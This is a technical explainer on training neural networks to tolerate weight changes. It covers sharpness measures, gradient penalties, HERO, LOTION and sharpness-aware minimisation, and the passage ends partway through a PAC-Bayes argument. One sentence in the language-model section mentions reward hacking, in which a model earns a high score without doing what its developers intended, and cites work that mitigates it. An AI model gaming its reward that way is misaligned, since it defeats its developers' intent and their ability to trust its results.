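# Training neural networks to tolerate changes in their weights: adversarial weight perturbation, sharpness-aware minimisation and gradient penalties

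## What it means for a model to be robust to changes in its weights

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals as they pass from layer to layer. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights and a large language model has billions. Training sets their values, but they often change afterwards. Chips store weights imprecisely, engineers round them to save memory, and people who download a model train it further. Weight robustness is how little a model's loss or behaviour changes when its weights are altered in such ways.

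The loss, written L(w) for weights w, measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each of many thousands of steps, standard training computes the gradient on a new minibatch (a small random sample of the training examples) and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It measures curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the Hessian determines how fast the loss rises for small movements. Researchers call a minimum sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if it rises slowly.

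### Which changes, how bad, and measured how

Defining a model's robustness to weight changes requires choosing which changes to consider, whether to use the worst case or the average over them, and what to measure after the change. Published results differ in all three choices, so many are hard to compare.

The weight perturbation δ is the change added to the weights w. A per-weight bound limits the change in each weight to at most ρ, the perturbation radius, so the allowed perturbed weights form a box around w. A total-length bound requires √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ρ, so they form a ball around w. Random noise has no hard boundary, and each δᵢ is drawn from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

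With many weights, the box and the ball are very different. If each of a billion weights moves by 0.001, the weight vector moves a distance of about 32. In a ball of radius 0.001, one weight can move by 0.001 only if all the others stay fixed. The box contains the ball of the same radius, so robustness over the box is the stricter requirement, as Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*.

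Sharpness is the rise in loss when the weights move a set distance, and it comes in a worst-case and an average version:

- worst-case sharpness = the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ of size at most ρ
- average sharpness = the expected value of L(w + δ) − L(w) when δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) relates sharpness to the Hessian of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, for small changes to the weights, worst-case sharpness within a ball of radius ρ is about ρ²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Average sharpness, under random changes with standard deviation σ in each weight, is about σ²/2 times the trace. For n weights, setting σ = ρ/√n makes the two kinds of change about equal in length, and the average rise in loss is then about ρ²/2 times the mean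 eigenvalue. If a network has a million weights, with curvature 1 in a hundred directions and 0 in the rest, a change in the worst direction raises the loss about 10,000 times as much as a typical random change of the same length.

Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness depends more on the slope than on the curvature. It is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient over a ball of radius ρ, and roughly ρ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries over a box of half-width ρ. Under random noise, the effect of the slope averages out because a random step is as likely to go downhill as uphill.

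The loss is a convenient measure of robustness because it has a gradient, but users care about accuracy, and the loss can rise a good deal before any answer changes. The class margin is the gap between the model's score for its top answer and its score for the runner-up. It also has a gradient, and it is more closely tied to accuracy because it reaches zero at the point where the answer changes. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every weight in the final layer changes by up to ρ, the margin shifts by at most 2ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the inputs to that layer. For a model from which developers have removed some knowledge, the relevant measure is whether that knowledge comes back, which may barely affect the ordinary loss.

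### Where the changes come from

Analogue in-memory computing chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiply in place, which saves the energy of moving data. The conductance never quite matches its target. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, put the error at 1 to 10% of the target value for existing devices. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, divide the error into programming noise, which remains after the chip has written a cell; read noise, which fluctuates while the chip runs; and drift, which is a slow fall in conductance.

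Gaussian noise is the natural model here, but a single standard deviation for the whole network is too crude. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a formula that Le Gallo and colleagues fitted in 2023 to measurements from a 64-core chip. With their coefficients, the noise on a weight of zero has a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the largest weight in its column, while the noise on the largest weight has a standard deviation of about 12% of that weight. Drift also breaks the assumption that errors average to zero, although Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, argue that a constant shift in the weights can cancel any non-zero mean. A harder problem is that the noise differs from chip to chip, so a model meant for many chips cannot be trained against the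 exact noise on each one.

Post-training quantisation rounds a finished model's weights to a coarse grid without retraining. If the grid points lie a distance b apart and the grid reaches the largest weights, no weight moves by more than b/2. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore model rounding as a per-weight bound with ρ = b/2. This bound is pessimistic because it allows the most harmful combination of upward and downward moves, while rounding produces one particular combination that was not chosen for its harm. Rounding error is also deterministic. Büchel and colleagues found that applying rounding during training did not make language models satisfactorily robust to analogue noise, which they explain by the models overfitting to that one deterministic error.

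Memory faults fit neither the box nor the ball. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) examine single bit flips in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in deep learning. A flip in the fraction part changes a weight by at most half its value, but a flip of the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. No radius that is useful for training covers such a change. Ko and colleagues report that one flip at a critical position significantly reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They correct such errors in the memory, which looks like the right place to deal with exponent flips.

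For bit errors in general, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, count flipped bits and ignore how far the weights move. In their random model, each stored bit flips with probability p. In their adversarial model, an attacker chooses which bits to flip, up to a fixed number. Stutz and colleagues store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, where a flip cannot move a weight far outside the format's range, so training has a realistic chance of helping.

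Deliberate further training is the kind of weight change that the standard perturbation sets describe least well. Someone starts from w and runs more gradient steps on data of their own choosing, so the reachable weights depend on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. If the gradients have norm at most G, k plain gradient steps with learning rate η keep the weights within a ball of radius kηG around w. But that ball also contains many weights the training would not reach, because the steps follow the gradient of the new objective, which is neither a random direction nor the direction that most raises the original loss. In a relearning attack, which is brief further training meant to restore removed knowledge, the attacker wants the rest of the model to keep working. A model could therefore be at a very flat minimum of its ordinary loss and still regain the knowledge.

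### The rescaling problem

Sharpness, as defined above, can change when the network's function does not. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU layer by 10 makes its outputs 10 times larger, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels this, so the network's output is unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that such rescaling still changes the gradient and the Hessian. In the first layer, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 10 and the curvature within the layer by a factor of 100, and in the second layer both grow by the same factors.

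A simple case is a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that outputs w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). It has one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within a ball of radius 0.1 | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |
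| Largest eigenvalue after scaling by weight size | 2 | 2 |

A large enough factor can make a minimum as sharp as one likes. Dinh and colleagues used this to challenge the theory that flat minima explain why networks do well on unseen data. It is a serious objection to that theory, because the sharper network computes the same function and so has the same accuracy.

How rescaling affects a network's robustness to weight changes depends on the noise. If every weight has an error of the same absolute size, the rescaled network really is more fragile, because an error of 0.1 can cancel a weight of 0.1. If errors grow in proportion to the weights, as they roughly do on analogue chips, the two networks are equally robust and the ordinary Hessian is misleading. Jacobson and colleagues scale their test noise to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that produces one output channel)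 so that rescaling a network cannot reduce the noise's effect.

Adaptive sharpness makes the same correction to the measurement by letting each weight move in proportion to its size, which produces the last row of the table. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this measure is unaffected by any multiplication of weights that preserves the function. Their proof does not cover additions, which can also preserve the function. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines one such case, in which adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's final layer leaves all its class probabilities unchanged. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness only after removing function-preserving symmetries.

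### Unseen data and manipulated inputs

Two other properties, both measured with the weights unchanged, are often discussed under the same headings as weight robustness. Accuracy on unseen data is how well a model performs on new, ordinary examples. Input robustness is how well it performs on inputs that someone has manipulated, typically by adding a small, carefully chosen pattern to an image.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With ordinary training, its accuracy on test images was 79.31%, but this fell to 47.09% at the strongest weight noise they tested, 0.07. The same network trained with random weight noise scored slightly lower with its weights intact, at 77.05%, but 61.36% under the same noise. Someone choosing between the two models by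 clean accuracy would therefore pick the one that does worse on noisy hardware. These figures are averages over three training runs and ten noise draws. The spread between draws was under three points, so sampling does not explain the 14-point gap under noise.

Robustness to input changes does not guarantee robustness to weight changes. The standard way to make a model robust to input changes is adversarial training, which trains it on inputs altered within a small bound to raise the loss. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that models trained this way were at least as vulnerable to worst-case weight changes as ordinary ones. They tested four-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so their results show that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other, but give little evidence of how often this happens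 in large models.

Sharpness is a poor guide to accuracy on unseen data as well. Across 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet image collection, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more closely than it tracked test error. A method that lowers sharpness may still improve accuracy, but accuracy has to be measured separately.

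### Three ways to train for it

A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the norm of the loss's gradient, which guides training towards weights where the loss is less steep. At each step, worst-case training methods such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) move the weights to roughly the nearby point where the loss is highest, compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights. Random weight perturbation (RWP) does the same but uses a random nearby point.

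Random weight perturbation (RWP) is the oldest and simplest of these methods. Joshi and colleagues trace it to 1994 work by Murray and colleagues, who were already considering analogue hardware. For each minibatch, the algorithm draws fresh noise δ with variance σ², computes the gradient of the loss at w + δ, removes the noise and uses that gradient to update w. Over many minibatches this minimises the expected value of L(w + δ), which for small noise is about L(w) plus σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. RWP therefore penalises average curvature without computing second derivatives.

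Studies differ on how much noise to train with. Joshi and colleagues generally got their best accuracy when the training noise was close to the noise the model would face in use, and adding more helped slightly at most. Jacobson and colleagues did better with more training noise than test noise at every level they tried, and the advantage grew as the test noise increased.

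## Gradient penalties: making the loss less steep around the trained weights

A gradient penalty follows from a formula for how much a small weight change can raise the loss. The formula is accurate where the loss is steep but fails where it is level and sharply curved, and training often ends in such places.

### Deriving the penalty

For a small weight perturbation δ, calculus gives a first-order approximation of the loss at the new weights:

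L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient of L at w, and gᵢ is the slope for weight i. The terms after L(w) are the predicted rise in loss.

Suppose each weight can move by at most ρ. Then gᵢδᵢ is largest, at ρ|gᵢ|, when weight i moves the full distance in its uphill direction. The bound applies to each weight separately, so all the weights can do this at once, and the total rise is ρ(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁.

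Suppose instead that the total length of δ is at most ρ. If one weight moves further, the others have to move less, and the rise is largest when δ points along the gradient. This largest rise is ρ√(g₁² + … + gₙ²), which is ρ times the gradient's ordinary length, or ℓ2 norm, written ‖g‖₂. Each bound on the perturbation has a matching norm for the gradient, called the dual norm.

A gradient penalty adds the matching norm to the loss, so that training minimises L(w) + λ‖g‖. When the penalty coefficient λ equals ρ, this sum is the first-order estimate of the worst loss within the allowed perturbations. Because ρ only multiplies the norm, lowering the norm reduces the predicted rise in loss for every ρ. Alizadeh and colleagues consider this the main attraction for quantisation. For example, a phone could store one set of weights and round them to 4 bits only when its battery runs low, without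 retraining.

The choice of norm matters a great deal in large networks. If a million weights each have a gradient of 0.001, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 1 and the ℓ1 norm is 1,000, so moving every weight by up to 0.001 could raise the loss by about 1. If one weight has a gradient of 1 and the others have 0, both norms are 1, and moving every weight by up to 0.001 could raise the loss by only about 0.001. An ℓ2 penalty would be the same for both models, although the first is a thousand times more exposed to worst-case rounding.

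The gradient's ℓ1 norm can be up to √n times its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 penalty guarantees robustness to per-weight changes only if it shrinks the ℓ2 norm to around 1/√n. Alizadeh and colleagues found this hard to achieve. In a conventionally trained network, the ℓ2 norms they measured were small, but the ℓ1 norms were orders of magnitude larger.

This argument assumes the worst case, which rounding rarely produces. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly across grid cells of width b, the first-order change in loss averages zero, with a standard deviation of b/√12 times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. For the million-weight example with b = 0.002, that is about 0.0006, compared with a worst case of 1. The ℓ2 norm is therefore the relevant one if rounding errors behave like independent noise, but theory alone does not determine which penalty is better for rounding.

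### Computing the gradient of a gradient

To minimise the penalty, training needs the penalty's own gradient. In each common version this is the Hessian H multiplied by a vector:

| Penalty | Its gradient with respect to the weights |
|---|---|
| ‖g‖₂ | H g / ‖g‖₂ |
| ½‖g‖₂² | H g |
| ‖g‖₁ | H sign(g), where sign(g) replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0 |

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) penalise the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, while Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) penalise its square in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*. The effect of the squared penalty weakens as the gradient shrinks, whereas the effect of the unsquared penalty depends only on the gradient's direction and the curvature.

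For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, far too many to compute at each step. But training needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which can be computed in two ways.

Double backpropagation computes the product exactly. Ordinary backpropagation runs the network forwards to find the loss and then works back through the layers to find g. Double backpropagation continues the calculation to ‖g‖ and then differentiates the whole chain, including the first backward pass:

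∇‖g‖₂ = ∇√((∂L/∂w₁)² + … + (∂L/∂wₙ)²) = H g / ‖g‖₂

Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself, which standard software such as PyTorch does automatically. The method dates from 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun used it to penalise gradients with respect to a network's inputs. Its main drawback is that it takes more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the backward pass as well as those of the forward pass.

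A finite-difference penalty estimates the product from two ordinary gradients. If v is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

H v ≈ [∇L(w + r v) − ∇L(w)] / r

The algorithm computes the gradient at w, moves the weights a distance r uphill, computes the gradient again, and divides the difference by r. It then returns to w, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the ordinary gradient. The combined direction for the update is

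(1 − λ/r) ∇L(w) + (λ/r) ∇L(w + r v)

When λ = r, only the second gradient remains, and the update is the same as in sharpness-aware minimisation.

The distance r can be neither too large nor too small. For a single weight with loss w⁴/4, at w = 1, the exact value of H v is 3, while the formula gives 3.31 for r = 0.1 and 3.03 for r = 0.01. The error shrinks with r, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses much of that precision. Karakida and colleagues saw numerical instability when the step was too small.

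They also showed that the finite-difference formula gives the average curvature along the path from w to the second point. If the loss is quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere and the formula is exact for any r. In a real network the curvature varies, so changing r changes what the penalty measures. Karakida and colleagues got higher test accuracy from fairly large uphill steps than from double backpropagation. They measured this accuracy on unseen data with the weights unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also set out to improve this kind of accuracy, so neither result shows that the models tolerate weight changes better.

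### Testing the penalty on rounded networks

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the first clear test of a gradient penalty for weight robustness. They trained ResNet-18 and a VGG-style network, an older and simpler design, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They also trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Their penalty added the ℓ1 norms of the gradients with respect to the weights and the activations. They included the activations, which are the signals passing between layers, because they rounded those too.

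They switched the penalty on only for the last 15 epochs (passes through the training data) or in a separate fine-tuning phase, because gradients shrink without it earlier in training and computing it made each epoch five to nine times as long. They searched for a value of λ that did not reduce the accuracy of the unrounded model, and did no rounding during the search.

The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. On CIFAR-10, the activations have 4 bits whenever the weights are rounded. On ImageNet, weights and activations have the same number of bits. The last column is for quantisation-aware fine-tuning, which simulates rounding during training and here uses a separate model for each bit-width.

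| Network and weight precision | No penalty | ℓ2 penalty | ℓ1 penalty | Fine-tuned for that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10, unrounded | 92.49 | 91.88 | 92.63 | – |
| 8 bits | 79.10 | 86.64 | 89.74 | 91.28 |
| 6 bits | 78.84 | 86.14 | 89.78 | 90.25 |
| 4 bits | 11.47 | 63.93 | 85.99 | 89.79 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, unrounded | 93.54 | 93.31 | 93.36 | – |
| 8 bits | 85.51 | 84.50 | 88.70 | 89.10 |
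| 6 bits | 85.35 | 84.99 | 88.45 | 90.77 |
| 4 bits | 83.98 | 83.82 | 87.62 | 89.98 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, unrounded | 69.70 | 68.34 | 70.07 | – |
| 8 bits | 69.20 | 68.02 | 69.92 | 70.06 |
| 6 bits | 63.80 | 64.52 | 66.39 | 69.63 |
| 4 bits | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 57.50 |

The ℓ1 penalty beat the ℓ2 penalty in every row, usually by several points. Fine-tuning for the exact bit-width did even better, but the fine-tuned models performed badly under coarser rounding than they were trained for. The VGG-like network fine-tuned for 8-bit weights fell to 32.83% accuracy at 4 bits, while the one trained with the ℓ1 penalty kept 85.99%. The penalty therefore has an advantage when the final precision is not known in advance.

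The activations were rounded too, so it is less clear how much of this is robustness to weight changes. Comparing 8-bit with 4-bit weights on CIFAR-10, where the activations stay at 4 bits, is one way to separate the two effects. For the VGG-like network, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by 68 points without a penalty and by under 4 points with the ℓ1 penalty, which is a large gain in weight robustness. For ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 1.5 points without the penalty and 1.1 with it. Most of the benefit for ResNet-18 was already there with 8-bit weights, so it probably came from better tolerance of rounded activations.

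On ImageNet, a harder task, the penalty failed at 4 bits. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that λ was too small for such coarse rounding, since they had chosen it to preserve the unrounded model's accuracy. Raising λ to 0.05 increased the 4-bit accuracy to 55.32%, close to the fine-tuned model's, but lowered the unrounded accuracy by about six points, to 64.02%.

### The problem of zero gradients

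The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so any penalty on its norm is also zero, even if the loss rises steeply nearby. As the previous section explained, the worst rise within a ball of radius ρ around a minimum is about ρ²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. With ρ = 0.1, the worst rise is about 0.5 if that eigenvalue is 100, and about 0.005 if it is 1. The gradient penalty is zero in both cases, although the worst rise is a hundred times larger in the first.

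Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) made this objection to the ℓ1 penalty in *HERO*. Using a second-order approximation, they derived a distance within which every weight can move without the loss rising by a given amount c. As training drives the gradient to zero, this distance approaches √(2c/(nv)), where n is the number of non-zero weights and v is the largest eigenvalue. For a million weights and a rise of 0.1, it is about 0.00045 when v is 1 and 0.000045 when v is 100. Once the gradient is zero, increasing the distance further requires reducing the curvature.

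Alizadeh and colleagues knowingly left out the curvature. They point out that finding the worst second-order rise under a per-weight bound is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a cruder bound based on the largest eigenvalue.

The HERO training method penalises the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Calculating this sum properly would require measuring how the gradient changes in many random directions, so HERO measures the change only in the direction of the gradient, on the grounds that curvature is often high there. It scales the step in that direction to the size of each layer's weights, so the step does not shrink when the gradient does. HERO also computes its main gradient at the shifted weights, as sharpness-aware minimisation does.

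Yang and colleagues tested HERO by rounding the weights of image classifiers. With 4-bit weights on CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, scored 93.45% with HERO, 87.34% with the ℓ1 penalty and 85.88% with ordinary training. Without the curvature penalty, HERO still takes the gradient at shifted weights, and this version scored 91.61%. Rounding lowered its accuracy by about 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for full HERO and 6.6 for ordinary training. Most of the added robustness therefore came from the shifted gradient, and only about one point came from the curvature penalty.

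The gradient can also be a poor guide to the direction of greatest curvature. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) analysed training that minimises the loss a short step along the gradient. They proved that, in the limit of very small steps and among minima with equal loss, this objective favours the one whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is lowest, while robustness to the worst change depends on the largest eigenvalue. Anyone using a method that measures curvature along the gradient therefore needs some other reason to expect the gradient to line up with the sharpest direction.

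### Why the penalty still has an effect

The zero-gradient objection is incomplete, because the ℓ1 penalty helped a fully trained VGG-like network. The penalty can help in practice for several reasons.

The penalty acts throughout the approach to a minimum. At a distance of 0.01 from the minimum, the slope is 1 if the curvature is 100, and 0.01 if the curvature is 1. The penalty is therefore much larger near a sharp minimum than near a flat one, and it can steer training towards the flat one before the weights settle. Minibatch training also keeps the weights moving around a minimum. If these movements have variance s² in every direction, the squared gradient norm averages s² times the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues, which is the same sum that HERO penalises.

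A further reason is that training normally computes the penalty on minibatches. Suppose that two minibatches have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight. The gradient of the overall loss is zero, but the average squared minibatch gradient is 9. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write this as a general formula:

average squared norm of the minibatch gradients = squared norm of the full gradient + average squared deviation from the full gradient

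At a minimum, only the first term on the right has to be zero. If the model's predicted probabilities match those of the data, then by a standard result in statistics the average squared gradient norm for a single example equals the trace of the Hessian. For random minibatches of B examples, the second term is then about the trace divided by B, so a gradient penalty does penalise average curvature at the minimum, and more strongly for smaller minibatches.

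This stops working for a model that fits every training example exactly, because all the minibatch gradients are then zero. For example, the two settings of the two-weight network in the previous section have largest eigenvalues of 2 and 100.01, but both fit the single example exactly, so the penalty is zero for both. Large image classifiers can come close to a perfect fit, so the penalty may need to act before the fit is complete.

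Smith and colleagues also showed that ordinary training includes a weak gradient penalty. With a small learning rate η, minibatch training behaves on average as if it were minimising the loss plus η/4 times the average squared minibatch gradient norm. A larger learning rate should therefore make training avoid steep regions more strongly. The proof requires the learning rate times the number of minibatches per epoch to be small, which they call an extreme approximation. The result is therefore a rough guide to real training runs.

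### Curvature penalties in language models

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) varied the learning rate of OLMo2-7B, an open language model, while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Larger learning rates reduced the quantisation errors, the largest eigenvalue and the trace. This is consistent with an implicit gradient penalty, but the learning rate also affects training in many other ways.

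Explicit penalties on the weight gradient seem to be rare in work on quantising language models. The closest recent method penalises curvature. Kwun, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *LOTION*, start from randomised rounding, in which each weight goes up or down to a neighbouring grid point with probabilities that make the average error zero. The slope's effect then averages out, and for small errors the expected rise in loss is approximately

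½ (H₁₁σ₁² + H₂₂σ₂² + … + Hₙₙσₙ²), with σᵢ² = s²Δᵢ(1 − Δᵢ)

Here Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i, s is the distance between grid points, and Δᵢ is how far the weight lies above the lower grid point, as a fraction of s. A weight on a grid point adds nothing to the penalty, and one halfway between two points adds the most. The penalty depends directly on curvature, so it can remain positive where the true gradient is zero.

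For language models, Kwun and colleagues estimate each Hᵢᵢ from the squares of past gradients and treat it as a constant when they differentiate the penalty. This avoids double backpropagation, but it means that the penalty's gradient mainly moves weights towards nearby grid points, most strongly in high-curvature directions, and does not directly move the model to a flatter region. LOTION therefore depends on a particular rounding grid, unlike the ℓ1 penalty.

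Kwun and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 300 million weights and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Training method | 150 million weights | 300 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then rounding | 3.864 | 3.606 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 3.315 | 3.223 |
| LOTION | 3.276 | 3.103 |

LOTION's advantage over quantisation-aware training was 0.04 for the smaller model and 0.12 for the larger one. An advantage of 0.12 corresponds to about 11% lower perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. At 8 bits, all three methods were within 0.01 of each other. Both models are small by current standards, and two sizes are too few to establish that the advantage grows with scale.

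For larger models, researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation. In *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) wanted to penalise the Hessian trace for the attention logits, the scores that determine how much each word draws on the others. They judged this intractable for large models, so they added random noise to the logits during fine-tuning, which penalises the same trace on average. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the noise improved the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 37.40 to 31.47 when they quantised the model with GPTQ, but worsened it slightly, from 8.31 to 8.47, with SpinQuant, which worked much better to begin with.

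Other recent work on language models either penalises the gradient or deals with rounding, but doesn't do both. *HESTIA* (2026) calculates the Hessian trace for models with about 1.58 bits per weight, but uses it to decide how quickly to introduce rounding during training, not as a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a finite-difference penalty on the weight gradient to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) aim for robustness to rounding by training models at perturbed weights instead of adding a penalty.

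## Sharpness-aware minimisation: training at the worst nearby weights

A gradient penalty shrinks towards zero near a minimum because the gradient does. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) avoids this by moving the weights a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss before computing the gradient. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to improve accuracy on unseen data, and saw tolerance of weight changes as a way to do this. The next section covers adversarial weight perturbation, a nearly identical procedure published by another group, which also alters the inputs.

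### The objective and the algorithm

SAM looks for the weights w that minimise the worst loss in a ball around them:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

This maximum equals L(w) plus the worst-case sharpness at w, so training has to keep both low. Foret and colleagues also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take far too long, so SAM uses the first-order approximation from the previous section. The worst perturbation in the ball then points along the gradient g and has length ρ:

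ε = ρ g / ‖g‖₂

One training step then has four lines:

1. Draw a minibatch and compute its gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Compute ε = ρ g / ‖g‖₂.
3. Compute the gradient of the same minibatch's loss at w + ε.
4. Return to w and subtract the learning rate times the gradient from line 3.

Each line makes an approximation. Line 1 uses a minibatch in place of the full training set, so ε is the worst perturbation for those examples only. Line 2 treats the loss as linear inside the ball and takes a single uphill step instead of searching more carefully with several. Lines 3 and 4 treat ε as a constant, although it depends on w. Differentiating ε too would add the term (ρ/‖g‖₂) H (G − (G·u)u) to the update, where H is the Hessian, G is the gradient at w + ε and u is g scaled to length 1. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation.

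For example, the loss L = ½(3w₁² + 4w₂²) has curvature 3 along w₁ and 4 along w₂. The weights are currently (1, 1), with ρ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient there is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the perturbation is ε = 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4).

| | Plain gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at which it computes the update gradient | (1, 1) | (1.3, 1.4) |
| Update gradient | (3, 4) | (3.9, 5.6) |
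| New weights | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.61, 0.44) |

SAM increased the first part of the gradient by 30% and the second by 40%. On a quadratic loss, SAM multiplies the gradient in a direction of curvature h by 1 + ρh/‖g‖₂. It therefore descends faster in sharper directions, and the difference grows as the gradient shrinks.

The approximations cause very little error here. The loss is 3.5 at (1, 1) and 6.455 at SAM's perturbed weights, while the true maximum in the ball is 6.458, at about (1.281, 1.414). By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the objective equals the gradient of the loss at that maximum, which is (3.84, 5.65). SAM's approximation gives (3.9, 5.6), and restoring the dropped term would give (3.84, 5.66).

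### How well the approximations hold in real networks

Foret and colleagues tested two of the shortcuts. They first let SAM take several uphill steps per update. One step was enough to find the worst nearby weights for most of training, but not near the end. On CIFAR-10, the estimated rise in training error at the end was 0.17 in runs with one uphill step and 2.26 in runs with five. The test error was 2.77% for both, so a much better search for the worst weights did not improve accuracy.

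Foret and colleagues then restored the dropped term while training a WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet. For the first half of training, the updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction. Later their directions diverged. The version without the term needs less computation, yet it ended with the lower test error, and they could not explain why.

Wen and colleagues have since suggested an answer for training on full-data gradients. As the previous section described, minimising the loss one short step up the gradient, with every derivative included, reduces the wrong eigenvalue of the Hessian. They proved that SAM's two approximations are each misleading alone, but together reduce worst-case sharpness as intended. Restoring the missing term may therefore undo this effect.

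It is still not obvious why a gradient computed at one point should be a good update for another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that, starting from w, the gradient at w + ε points more closely towards the worst weights in the neighbourhood than the gradient at w does. They prove this for losses that are close to quadratic and curve upwards, provided the neighbourhood is large enough. It also holds in the example above. Moving 0.5 from (1, 1) along (3.9, 5.6), the gradient at w + ε, gives a loss of 6.4576, which is closer to the true maximum than the 6.455 found along (3, 4), the gradient at w.

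Chen and Zhou's plots of a ResNet-18 in training show that SAM's estimate of the direction to the worst nearby weights is often inaccurate and varies a lot in quality. Extra uphill steps can make the estimate worse, because the path curves and the final gradient is then a poor guide from the starting point. Their method, XSAM, tries a few dozen directions once per epoch and moves away from the one with the highest loss. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.93% to 81.24%, and ResNet-50's on ImageNet from 77.04% to 77.22%. Finding the worst nearby weights more accurately therefore seems to improve accuracy a little.

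### The PAC-Bayes argument

Foret and colleagues justify SAM with a bound on the loss on new data. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies models whose weights are random. The argument has four steps:

1. Let Q be the distribution of the random weights, and let P be another distribution, chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − p, the average loss on new data is at most the average training loss plus √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(N/p)) / (2(N − 1))]. Here N is the number of training examples and KL(Q‖P) is a standard measure of how far Q is from P.
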